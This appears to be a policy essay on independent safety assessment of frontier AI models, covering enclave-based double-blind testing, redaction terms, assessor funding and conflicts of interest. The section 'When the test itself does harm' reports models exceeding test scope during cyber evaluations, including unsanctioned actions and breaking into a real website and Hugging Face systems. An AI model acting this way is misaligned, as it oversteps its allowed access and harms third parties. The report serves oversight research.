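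0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

so more than a third of such assessments would miss the ability completely. The assessor would need 149 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A company that is worried about copying could raise the limit for an agreed set of tasks and review unusual patterns outside it.

### Testing a model that nobody hands over

Companies want to keep their models secret from assessors, who want to keep their test questions secret from companies. A secure enclave could help protect both. It is a sealed part of a computer whose memory the hardware encrypts, so that even the machine's owner should not be able to read it. The enclave can also produce a signed proof of which program it is running.

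An ordinary enclave protects one user from the company that owns the computer. An assessment has two users who distrust each other. Each wants to check the other's program for hidden ways to copy its secrets, yet neither wants to reveal all of its own code. Engineers led by Andrew Trask of OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, designed a procedure for this, which MINT Research describes:

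1. Both sides submit their code and black out the parts that contain trade secrets.
2. Software checks that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can reach the network.
3. Both sides approve the program and agree who will receive the results.
4. The enclave proves that it is running the approved program, and each side sends in its encrypted material.
5. The program runs, and only the agreed recipient can read the output.

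On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced what it called the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary model of this class. AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on unused safety questions from MLCommons, an industry group that runs AI benchmarks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own questions about harmful content. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* confirms that both sets of questions were unpublished. Only AVERI decrypted and graded the answers in its test. It then sent Google a confidential report, and nobody published a score.

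The trial used a single graphics processor and a model that Google had introduced as the fastest and cheapest in its family. The technical report gives the computing overhead as under 5%, but that figure comes from earlier measurements by the chip maker Nvidia, not from the trial. Legal agreements and code reviews took far more effort than the computing, and Google's security, legal and engineering staff all took part in the work. Testing a leading model would probably require many processors working together, and the trial team named encrypted clusters as its next goal.

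The trial was still a large step up from an earlier one by Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) says they used GPT-2, an old public model, and public biology questions to rehearse a case where both would be secret. The run took under two hours once the material was in place. MINT Research reports that the test used five rows of data and that the computation itself took just over a minute.

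The August design also fell short of its promise. Converting all of Google's code into parts that outsiders could check was too much work, so AVERI accepted that some of it would stay hidden without the full safeguards. Google's own cloud service signed and checked the proof that the enclave was running the right program, so AVERI had to trust the company whose model it was testing. Running the enclave on another provider's machines would remove that dependence.

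Enclaves can also have ordinary security flaws. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes a review of a similar system, which Meta built so that AI features could process private messages without Meta reading them. The security firm found 28 problems, eight of which could have let attackers bypass the privacy protection, and described how they were fixed. A company putting its most valuable model into an enclave would want a similar review to find such flaws before attackers do.

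The main drawback for the assessor is reduced flexibility. Both sides must approve a program before it runs, so an assessor who notices something odd may have to wait for another approval before changing the test. This is tolerable for a fixed list of questions but a serious obstacle to elicitation, which depends on repeatedly adjusting the harness. The two sides could approve a flexible harness at the start and let the assessor change prompts freely, since prompts can stay encrypted as data. But a harness with web access would break the rule against network connections.

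An enclave can keep an assessor's questions from leaking into a future model's training, which is a weakness of ordinary remote testing, but it doesn't help the assessor find out how long staff tested or what they skipped. For documents too sensitive to share, Brundage and colleagues suggest that an AI system could summarise them for the assessor. That might work for a list of topics in the training data, but it would be a poor substitute for reading a disputed test report, because the summary could leave out the line that mattered.

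### When the test itself does harm

Assessors often switch off a model's safeguards to measure its full ability, and a model trying to break into a simulated network may reach a real one. Two such cases came to light in the summer of 2026, and OpenAI published an account of both on 4 August.

The UK's AI Security Institute had given models internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would. Besides GPT-5.6 Sol's two unsanctioned actions, it identified 17 events in which another company's models went beyond the test. The test began on 25 July. Monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and the institute contained the activity within about an hour. It told OpenAI on 3 August.

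The other case was a mistake. Irregular, the security firm, had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration left them connected. An invented target's name happened to match a real web address, and a model broke into the real site, apparently treating it as part of the exercise. Irregular paused the tests and told OpenAI on 29 July. It has also reported related incidents with other companies' models in the same test environment, so one assessor's faulty setup affected several developers.

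These incidents justify strict conditions for risky tests, but they are a weak reason to exclude outside assessors. Developers made similar mistakes in their own tests, and the break-in at Hugging Face was much larger. cash.ch's *OpenAI stärkt Sicherheitsmassnahmen bei Tests nach KI-Hacks* reports that models from Anthropic and Meta also entered other companies' systems during testing. Confidentiality can make such incidents worse if an assessor delays warning the victim until the developer agrees. Contracts should therefore let assessors immediately warn anyone whose systems a test has affected.

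OpenAI responded to the two outside cases by promising to review its approach to third-party testing within weeks. The review was to cover:

- how to identify risky evaluations and agree on their scope;
- when to allow internet access or weaker safeguards;
- what to require for isolation, passwords and monitoring;
- when to stop a test, and how quickly to report an incident.

Later in August OpenAI tightened isolation, network access and permissions across its own research systems, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*. It also suspended some tests until the new measures were fully in place, cash.ch reported. These changes followed an internal incident. As of 4 December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have published finished rules for assessors, so outsiders can't tell how far it has tightened those rules.

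Whatever the rules turn out to be, they could weaken the tests. A model that can't download tools may fail at an attack it could carry out on the open internet, and its low score would be falsely reassuring. Assessors could keep some realism by allowing a short list of websites or using a stored copy of the web. They should also spell out which systems the model may touch, which the institute had not fully done. Their report should state that the model had no live access, so readers know the score may be too low.

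## Who decides what the public may read?

Besides the safeguards described so far, which limit what an assessor can take out of a company, publication terms limit what the assessor can tell the public. An assessor may read a developer's test logs and reach a firm conclusion but be unable to show anyone the logs, because the developer has the right to redact the report, or remove confidential material, before publication.

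METR's study of research speed at Anthropic found no sign of a major shortage of ideas, computing power or data that would stop the company's progress in the next 12 months, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR added that its understanding of these possible obstacles had changed several times during the study and that it had no confidence in the conclusion. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic removed the analysis of the obstacles from the public version. Readers therefore know that METR is unsure, but can't tell whether the evidence was thin or contradictory.

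Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat reproduced. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that precisely describing what is speeding up Anthropic's research would be commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster, adding to the risks that worry METR. This is a good argument for redacting a study of how to accelerate AI research, but it would not justify hiding how long a company's staff spent on a safety test.

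### What the terms allow

Assessors had almost no right to publish at first. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that METR did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under confidentiality agreements, and had no right or responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. By August 2025, METR could at least describe what it had left out of its report on GPT-5. Answering a reader's question online, Lucas Sato listed details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report. He said that none of this affected METR's conclusions.

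Progress since then has been uneven. In a summer 2026 pilot, METR and Redwood tested OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. CNA reported that the assessors could not independently disclose OpenAI's redactions, though they could in some earlier work. The assessors said they expected more transparency in future.

| Assessment | What the developer may remove | What the assessor may say about it |
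|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood's pilot at OpenAI, summer 2026 | Sensitive information, from a summary that was already broad | Nothing without OpenAI's agreement |
| METR's study of research speed at Anthropic, November 2026 | Any non-public information | That Anthropic made redactions, and whether findings depended on them |
| METR's embedded team at Anthropic | Narrow categories, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture | What kind of material Anthropic removed, and whether METR thinks the removal was justified |
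| Apollo's pilot at OpenAI | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion | How the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them |
| Transluce's pilot at OpenAI | Intellectual property and other non-public information; all results on internal-only models | Whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |

METR's embedded team has the best terms. According to UA.News, Anthropic gave up the right to block the team's publications. In the research-speed study, a separate project, Anthropic could remove anything that was not already public. The embedded team's first major report will be a useful test of the stricter terms. If Anthropic again removes most of the evidence, it will have to fit the removals into a few narrow categories, and METR can publicly object.

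Apollo will publish two reports, one on whether training encouraged subversion and one on evaluations, internal use and detection. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may not withhold something merely because it is unfavourable, and this rule also covers redactions. The rule protects a report's conclusions better than its evidence, because OpenAI could leave in a sentence saying its tests were weak but remove the transcripts that prove it, on the ground that they contain confidential material. The rule is therefore as hard to enforce for redactions as it is for access.

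Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI receives it in advance and can request redactions. The announcement contains no equivalent of Apollo's rule about unfavourable findings. "Non-public information" is also a very wide category, since nearly everything an assessor sees on site is non-public. Transluce can escalate disagreements over redactions just as it can those over access, and the board's Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete findings in any case.

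The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is more serious than an ordinary redaction because it removes a whole subject from publication. It would matter most for a research model that the company never releases, since the ban might never end. If OpenAI had imposed the same ban on the Hugging Face investigators in August, they could have published findings about only the small minority of attacking agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Transluce may report that a restriction affected its conclusions, but a result about an internal model need not affect its conclusions about released ones. The board committee might then be the only outside reader to learn of that result.

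### Turning a conversation into a finding

Suppose an OpenAI employee tells Apollo that staff shortened a deception test from ten days to three. Apollo cannot simply publish this. It can look for the test calendar or transcript timestamps, and if these show three days, it has established the fact independently. Otherwise it can ask OpenAI for an attestation, a formal confirmation of what the employee said. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

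The rule has some merit, because an employee may misremember or know about only one of several tests, and a formal answer makes the company responsible for its accuracy. OpenAI has given attestations before, including the one to METR about GPT-5. But the rule lets the company control facts that only its staff can supply, such as why they shortened the test. A request for an attestation could also reveal the source, because only a few people on the approved list would know about a particular test.

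It would help if Apollo published the number of attestations it requested and the subject of each one OpenAI declined. If it reported only that "some" requests failed, readers could not tell whether OpenAI had disputed a minor date or refused to confirm that staff had skipped a test.

### What can a reader infer from a statement of limits?

The right to describe gaps is useful only if readers can learn something from the description. The hypothetical developer from earlier published a score of 30 out of 100, but its model would have scored 60 with a strong harness, above the developer's threshold of 50. The table shows four statements an assessor might make about this case.

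| What the assessor publishes | What a reader can infer | What the reader still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| The company refused us its strong harness, so we could not measure the model's limit | 30 is only a lower bound | Whether the limit is 31 or 90 |
| We used a stronger harness and conclude that the model needs safeguards; the company removed the score | The score was probably at least 50 | How far above 50 it was, and whether the test was fair |
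| The company removed details of the harness, which did not affect our conclusions | The assessor stands by the published conclusions | Whether another expert would agree |
| Nothing, because the contract forbids any mention of redactions | Nothing | Whether anything is missing |

The second statement almost reveals the number the company removed. A developer that wants to protect the number therefore has a reason to press for a vaguer conclusion too. METR had a related problem in its research-speed study, where some redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

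Readers may also want to know whether a refusal suggests that the company is hiding something. That depends on how often companies with nothing to hide refuse the same request. Imagine 100 developers, of which 20 have badly under-tested a model, and suppose that 16 of those 20 refuse to share their harness. If 40 of the 80 careful developers also refuse, to protect trade secrets, there are 56 refusals, and the chance that a refusing company has under-tested is

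16 / 56 ≈ 29%

which is not much higher than the 20% chance before the refusal. If only 4 of the careful developers refuse, the chance is 16 / 20 = 80%.

The numbers are made up, but they illustrate why narrow grounds for refusal matter to readers as well as assessors. When a contract lets a company refuse almost any request, readers learn very little from a refusal. Transluce has promised to publish its requests and OpenAI's answers. If other assessors do the same, readers will eventually be able to see which refusals are unusual.

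If an assessor mentions no important redactions, readers can reasonably assume there were none, but only if the assessor had the right to disclose them. Readers could not make that assumption after the summer pilot at OpenAI.

### How the companies and assessors argued over control

In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said assessors should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. On 13 October, however, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cited two people familiar with the private negotiations, who said both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what assessors could publish as late as 5 October. One of them said that by 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some assessors appeared to have moved on.

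Both companies disputed the description, at least in part. Anthropic said the description did not fit all of its discussions, and that assessors it had worked with before controlled their own methods, criteria, conclusions and publications. It reserved the right to comment on and approve new firms' reports while the two sides got to know each other. Two days later Anthropic announced METR's embedded team and its three tiers of assessors, which roughly follow this division. OpenAI said it did not want approval rights over the full text of reports, that its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that assessors could disclose major redactions.

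A contract that Reuters saw barred assessors from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Such clauses are common in the technology industry, but they can amount to editorial control if the company decides what counts as confidential. Measures under discussion to stop assessors from carrying secrets to rivals included having employees watch them work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

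Assessors and outside experts worried more about dependence. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that assessors know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so. The public letter on assessors' independence, which had more than 200 signatures by then, called for independent control of findings and protection from retaliation.

Assessors' own accounts support Chowdhury's point. METR and Redwood said they changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their Hugging Face report after feedback from OpenAI. They said OpenAI's redactions removed nothing else important to their conclusions. But they also said that worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents affected their drafting, editing and redactions.

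METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered several companies, is even more candid. METR offered participants a "silent exit option", apparently a way to withdraw without a public announcement. It objected to redactions only when it had strong reasons, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment. Leaving out claims it can't defend is good practice. The other choices show that a company can influence a report without redacting anything, because the assessor wants to be invited back.

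This pressure doesn't stop assessors from publishing criticism. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It objected to the size, wording and framing of a staff survey Anthropic had relied on, and said the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. Such criticism is relatively easy to publish because it concerns reasoning the company has already set out, whereas an assessor who finds an undisclosed test result needs the company's permission to reveal it.

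### The October dismissals

The three employees OpenAI dismissed during these negotiations, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, were all safety researchers. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it.

The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, published on 23 October, gives the most detailed account. On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that Astra used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak, and its security team asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. The team found that some of them had used disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher who had worked with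 METR on the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI dismissed all three about a week later, on 1 October, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* reproduces OpenAI's statement of 9 October. In it, the company described violations of its policies on sensitive information and a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had made public, and denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI told NPR there had been more than one violation and that the problem went beyond work with an outside assessor. OpenAI told the Journal that Signal was not an approved channel but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals.

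Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He wrote that talking to METR was his job. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he believes the real reason was his months of warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its models think. Balesni says the company told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He had shared with Greenblatt a proposal for keeping models' reasoning readable, but says he had permission to speak to him and had removed the company's secrets. Both men deny leaking anything, and Greenblatt denies being the source of any leak.

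Wang, by contrast, says OpenAI dismissed her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She had once needed that access for work and had asked the company to remove it. She says she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the access itself was not the problem.

The public evidence supports parts of both accounts. OpenAI had a real leak to investigate, and disappearing messages make it hard to determine later what anyone shared. Companies also have legitimate reasons not to publish details about former employees. But OpenAI has not said publicly what information the researchers mishandled, and they say it has not told them either. Without those details, outsiders can't tell whether the company punished a serious breach or treated ordinary contact with an assessor as one.

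The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the case to pull back from METR, but in November it signed new agreements with METR and three other organisations. METR has since hired Greenblatt. Korbak was still dissatisfied. NPR quotes him calling Altman's promise of employee-like access an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. As of 4 December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have published the evidence behind the dismissals.

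In their letter to OpenAI's leaders, the three also asked the company to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mowshowitz called clear and good rules a key early test of whether the company could repair the damage. Apollo's terms partly answer the request by establishing whom its team may speak to and how it can confirm what it hears. They do less to reassure an employee who worries about what will happen after revealing too much in an honest conversation.

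That uncertainty affects what the public can read, because an assessor can't ask OpenAI to attest to something everyone has been afraid to mention. Balesni wrote that former colleagues worried about searches of their personal phones, according to CNBC (2026). OpenAI would give up little by promising in writing not to punish staff for good-faith answers to an approved assessor, since it could still act against someone who sent model designs to a journalist.

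### Publish everything, tell the board, or wait?

Full publication gives readers the best chance to check an assessor's work, because outside experts could read the transcripts and notice a grading error or a missing test. But some evidence would help attackers or competitors, and a company that expected everything to be published would probably show assessors less. A fully published report could therefore be based on fewer documents than a redacted one.

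Reporting only to a regulator or board solves much of the secrecy problem and gives the evidence to people who may be able to act on it. A regulator would be more independent of the company than its board. Private reporting suits the results that Transluce can't publish. If an internal model at the invented developer scored 60, a board committee could press management for safeguards without revealing that the model existed. But the public would not learn whether the committee had read the report, and a committee that did nothing would face no criticism. The committee could reduce this problem by publishing when it received a report, how many recommendations the report made and how many the company had carried out.

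Delayed publication suits information that needs to stay secret only for a time. An assessor could publish its conclusions and the limits of its assessment immediately, the details of a flaw after the company repaired it, and results on an unreleased model at its launch. For a model that the company never releases, the contract could set a publication date, perhaps a year after the assessment. Transluce's published terms set no such date for redacted passages. After a year, the evidence would still help readers judge whether the assessor and the company had been right, though it would come too late to influence the release.

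Some material should stay secret, including users' conversations and instructions for making weapons. Someone other than the developer should check these redactions, as METR (2025) did with Anthropic's own sabotage report, finding them justified on balance. Nobody independent of both the developer and the assessor does the same for assessors' reports. A second assessor under the same confidentiality terms could compare the full and redacted reports and state whether the removed passages would change a careful reader's view.

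For under-testing, the best arrangement would be to publish a summary immediately, give the board the full findings, and set a date for releasing whatever no longer needs protection. The summary should always include the test budget details that OpenAI already asks assessors to report and the risk areas that the company's staff dropped.

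## Who should choose and pay the assessors, and are there enough of them?

An assessor that publishes bad news can lose a fee and the chance to be invited back, and a developer that hires its own assessor controls both. Other ways of paying assessors remove the developer's control over the fee, but under today's voluntary arrangements the developer still decides whom to let in. METR and Redwood took no money for their report on the Hugging Face break-in, yet they said that worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders had affected how they wrote it.

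### Four ways to pay

Anthropic pays Accenture directly. According to The Straits Times, each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the work over five years, and Anthropic justified paying the firm itself by the urgency of the task. As the client, Anthropic can presumably stop or decline to renew the work. Suppose that its billion all reached Accenture as fees, about $200 million a year, and that a harsh report in the first year raised the chance of losing the remaining four years by 10 percentage points. On average the report would cost Accenture

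0.1 × $800 million = $80 million

Accenture could absorb that, since it earns about $70 billion a year. But the same was true of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron. Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, less than 1% of the firm's revenue, and roughly half of that was for consulting. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, write that Andersen ignored signs of fraud because it didn't want to upset a valuable client. The partners who handled Enron had far more to lose than the firm as a whole.

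METR is funded by donations and says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. Transluce accepts no payment for its pilot at OpenAI. AVERI, which ran the sealed test of a Google model in August, took no compensation for it and refuses cash from leading AI companies and their executives, according to MINT Research. Developers can't cut off this funding, though they can still end an assessor's visit. Donors can also lose interest, and Koivula and Tlaie consider philanthropy too unpredictable to support the whole field.

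One proposal is a pooled fund to pay assessors. Each leading developer would contribute a fixed share of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, for instance 0.05%, or an estimated $10 million to $50 million per company on 2025 figures. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, decide who qualifies as an assessor, and choose and pay the assessors. It would also have a protected channel for reporting interference. A developer that disliked a report could not withhold the assessor's next payment, although it could leave the fund if membership were voluntary.

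Governments can pay too, as Britain does for its AI Security Institute. A company can't cut the institute's budget, but ministers can. A government can also stop an assessment by blocking access to models, even if no company objects. TVN24's *Apel w sprawie AI. Pionierzy chcą nowego organu*, a Polish news report from this autumn, says that the Trump administration had just lifted a block on giving American models to the institute for early testing.

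| Who pays | Example | Who can stop the money | Who can end the access | Likely effect on candour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Accenture at Anthropic | The developer | The developer | A harsh report could cost the assessor its fee and its place |
| The assessor's donors | METR; Transluce at OpenAI | The donors | The developer | No fee at stake, but the assessor still wants another invitation and may share its donors' outlook |
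| A pooled industry fund | Proposed by Koivula and Tlaie | The fund's managers; members, by leaving | The developer, unless members must admit whoever the fund sends | Better protected from any one company, but cautious about findings that embarrass all of them |
| Government | AI Security Institute | Ministers and legislators | The developer, where access is voluntary; sometimes another government | Freer to criticise companies than government policy |

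Anthropic says it would prefer pooled or government money in the long term. Pooled money would do little good without a rule limiting when members can refuse assessors. If each member could turn away the assessors it disliked, the fund's managers would soon stop sending them.

### A test of pooled payment in Gujarat

The best evidence on pooled payment comes from audits of factory pollution. The Indian state of Gujarat requires many factories to have private auditors measure their emissions, and the factories used to choose and pay the auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 factories, run with the state's regulator. The researchers randomly chose about half of the factories for a new system. They assigned auditors to these factories at random, paid the auditors a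 fixed fee from a central pool, and sent independent engineers to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in chimney smoke, but independent measurements put the figure at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, as would be expected if they were trying to please clients. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly in the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding better auditors. Factories in the new system also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest cuts at the worst polluters.

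The researchers changed several things at once, so the trial can't show how much of the improvement came from pooled payment and how much from random assignment or repeat measurements. A fund that only pooled the money might achieve much less.

The comparison with AI is weakest on measurement. An engineer can put a second probe in the same chimney and expect a similar number, but a model's score depends on the harness, the token budget and the tester's skill. To repeat a test, a second team would need the same checkpoint and tools. This is another reason for developers to share their tools, because a fund could then pay a second assessor to rerun a random sample of the first assessor's tests.

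Random assignment would also be difficult because assessors specialise. Gujarat had many auditors who could all do the same job, but a fund could not send a specialist in model internals to test whether a model would help someone work with pathogens. It could still choose at random when two or three organisations were qualified to do an assessment.

AI assessors also publish under their own names and depend on their reputations, so they seem unlikely to invent results on the scale seen in Gujarat. Under pressure, assessors in a small field are more likely to soften a conclusion or leave out an unflattering claim they are unsure of, and repeating the measurements wouldn't catch that.

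### The September letter and Accenture's other business

On 18 September 2026, the day Anthropic announced its deal with Accenture, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations published an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*. They included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and the leaders of several assessors. They asked every leading developer to embed assessors and set out what would make the results credible.

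The signatories wanted independent assessors that developers neither own nor govern, that have no other significant commercial business with developers, and that accept no reward contingent on their findings. They wanted assessors to keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. They also asked for funding that would continue after unflattering results, and for protection from retaliatory lawsuits. Developers should bring in several organisations with different expertise, let them say where they disagree, and give them the same access as highly privileged employees. Redactions should protect only critical interests, such as security and privacy, and should be completed within a time limit.

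These are sensible conditions, though some signatories would gain from them. According to its *Governance*, Transluce founded and chairs the forum. Transluce's chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, signed the letter in a personal capacity, and two months later Transluce accepted a pilot with less access than the letter called for. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who also signed, told NPR that the companies have all the bargaining power and can almost dictate terms. Transluce's choice supports his point, though it may have judged that a narrow pilot was the way to get a better one.

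Accenture does not meet the letter's condition on other business. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with the firm and said that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude. Accenture makes money by helping large companies adopt the product that another part of the firm now assesses, so an alarming report could frighten off its own customers. It has a similar partnership with OpenAI (Constellation Research, *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale*, 2025), which gives it a stake in the sales of two competing developers.

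Neither company has publicly answered the objection in detail. NPR found no mention of the potential conflict in their announcements. Accenture referred NPR to those announcements, and Anthropic did not reply. Anthropic acknowledged in September that the field has no settled way of funding independent assessors. The strongest defence is that Faculty, the unit doing the work, is a specialist business within Accenture, and that few other organisations could supply a large team quickly. A firm can separate its assessors from its salespeople by giving them different managers, budgets and bonuses. The public needs to know whether Accenture has done so, and whether anyone whose pay depends on sales of Claude can see or comment on Faculty's findings.

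On 15 October, Anthropic published its own test of independence, which requires that assessors hold no equity in the company they evaluate and not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is too large to depend on Anthropic for survival, so it could pass the financial part of that test and still fail the letter's test.

### METR's ties to Anthropic

METR takes no fee, so its critics focus on its people and donors. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Gyges argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR is too close to the company, has too few people, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has. Accountants generally can't audit someone they have lived with or dated, and Gyges thinks METR would probably have to recuse itself under equally strict rules.

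Much of the evidence comes from METR's own disclosures. METR works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some staff of AI companies. Some people who worked directly on one of its evaluations have close personal relationships with company staff. METR also wrote that free computing power and work with unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with developers. It uses free tokens for its own research and engineering as well as evaluations, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

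Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, a critical blog post, traces similar ties across the 12 members of the AI Evaluator Forum. Billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, many of them linked to effective altruism, a movement that treats the risk of AI catastrophe as a priority. The charities support assessors, and staff move between the companies, charities and assessors. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if oil companies replaced the AI companies in this arrangement. He anticipates the objections that donors have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles or that former employees have sold their shares, but argues that the structure damages public trust whatever the individuals intend.

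METR answers that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives and controls its own methods. That addresses the concern about fees, but Sacks also raised ties to investors, who can own a large part of a company without being executives. METR now has a conflict-of-interest policy, and one of its tests is whether a reasonable outsider who knew every detail of a conflict would trust the assessment materially less.

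METR's published work is the best evidence that it can still criticise Anthropic. In May it wrote that part of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and it later questioned whether the company's models had crossed an early-warning threshold. An assessor controlled by Anthropic would probably have written neither criticism. But both are fairly mild, and readers can't tell whether METR chose not to make others.

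It is also unclear which way METR's connections would bias it. Friends at Anthropic might incline it to be lenient, while donors who fear a catastrophe might welcome alarming results. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed could worry a regulator and please an investor. Using several assessors with different viewpoints, as the letter proposes, may therefore guard against bias better than further scrutiny of METR alone. If METR, a university group and a government institute reached the same conclusion, shared friendships would be unlikely to explain it.

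### Who joins the team, and where they work next

Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports experts' concern that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them. OpenAI also approves each member of some review teams. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, argued that a truly independent investigation would not leave the company with the final say on so much.

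The contract could allow the developer to reject members of the assessment team only on a short list of grounds, such as a failed background check or a current job with a competitor, and require written reasons. The assessor could then publish how many people the developer rejected and on which grounds, without naming them. Five rejections in a team of eight would be far more informative than one rejection on security grounds.

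Assessors have conflict rules of their own, and Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, finds several gaps in AEF-1, the forum's standard for assessors' working conditions. The standard asks whether anyone on the evaluation simultaneously works for the developer or a direct competitor. A person who left the company last month, or who has an offer from it, can truthfully answer no. He gives these examples:

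- One of the assessors who studied research speed at Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job, and the checklist recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. METR revealed the talks in its own disclosures.
- Tom Cunningham left OpenAI, joined METR and received credit on a METR report that covered OpenAI. His recent employment does not appear in that report's checklist.
- Luke Hewitt, who had been a consultant to OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion, later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated OpenAI's GPT-4o.

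These cases show that the form collects too little information, though none of them is evidence of a slanted result. Scientific journals usually ask about recent interests as well as current ones, and PNAS counts interests from the previous 48 months. Adding that period to the AEF-1 question would take almost no effort.

An assessor's financial tie to a competitor can matter as much as one to the developer. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's four assessors. If Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar Goodfire from the work. Bak-Coleman contrasts this with the rule for US heart-disease guidelines, which lets a panel member with a tie to a competing drug maker join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations that the tie affects. Under a similar rule, Goodfire could help OpenAI interpret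 a model's internals while another assessor judged whether the model was safe.

Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods, which are mandatory gaps between working for a developer and auditing one, in either direction. US law already makes senior bank examiners wait a year after leaving the job before they can work for a bank they examined. A similar rule for AI would remove auditors' worst incentive, which is to go easy on a future employer, but it would also shrink a very small pool of auditors. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies in their careers.

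Hiring restrictions could fall more on the developer, which has plenty of other people to hire. It could promise not to discuss jobs with an embedded assessor during the work or for a year afterwards, and the assessor's employer could remove anyone who breaks the rule from the team. Lawyers would need to check the clause, because agreements not to hire can break competition law and can be unfair to the employee. For people moving from a developer to an assessor, selling their shares matters more than a long wait. A former employee who still holds a developer's stock gains from a mild report on that company and from a damning one on its rivals.

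### Resident inspectors at reactors and banks

US nuclear plants have had on-site inspectors since the late 1970s. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission normally stations at least two at each operating site and moves them after at most seven years so that they don't grow too close to plant staff. Federal rules require the plant's owner to give them an office and the same immediate access as regular employees, and forbid staff to warn one another that an inspector is coming. The industry pays for nearly all of this through fees, but the inspectors can remain independent because Congress sets the commission's budget and a plant's owner can neither choose nor remove its inspectors.

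Even so, resident inspectors can miss a great deal. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had inspectors on site, discovered that leaking acid had eaten a cavity through the thick steel of the reactor's lid. The damage had built up over years, and only a thin lining was left to hold back the pressure.

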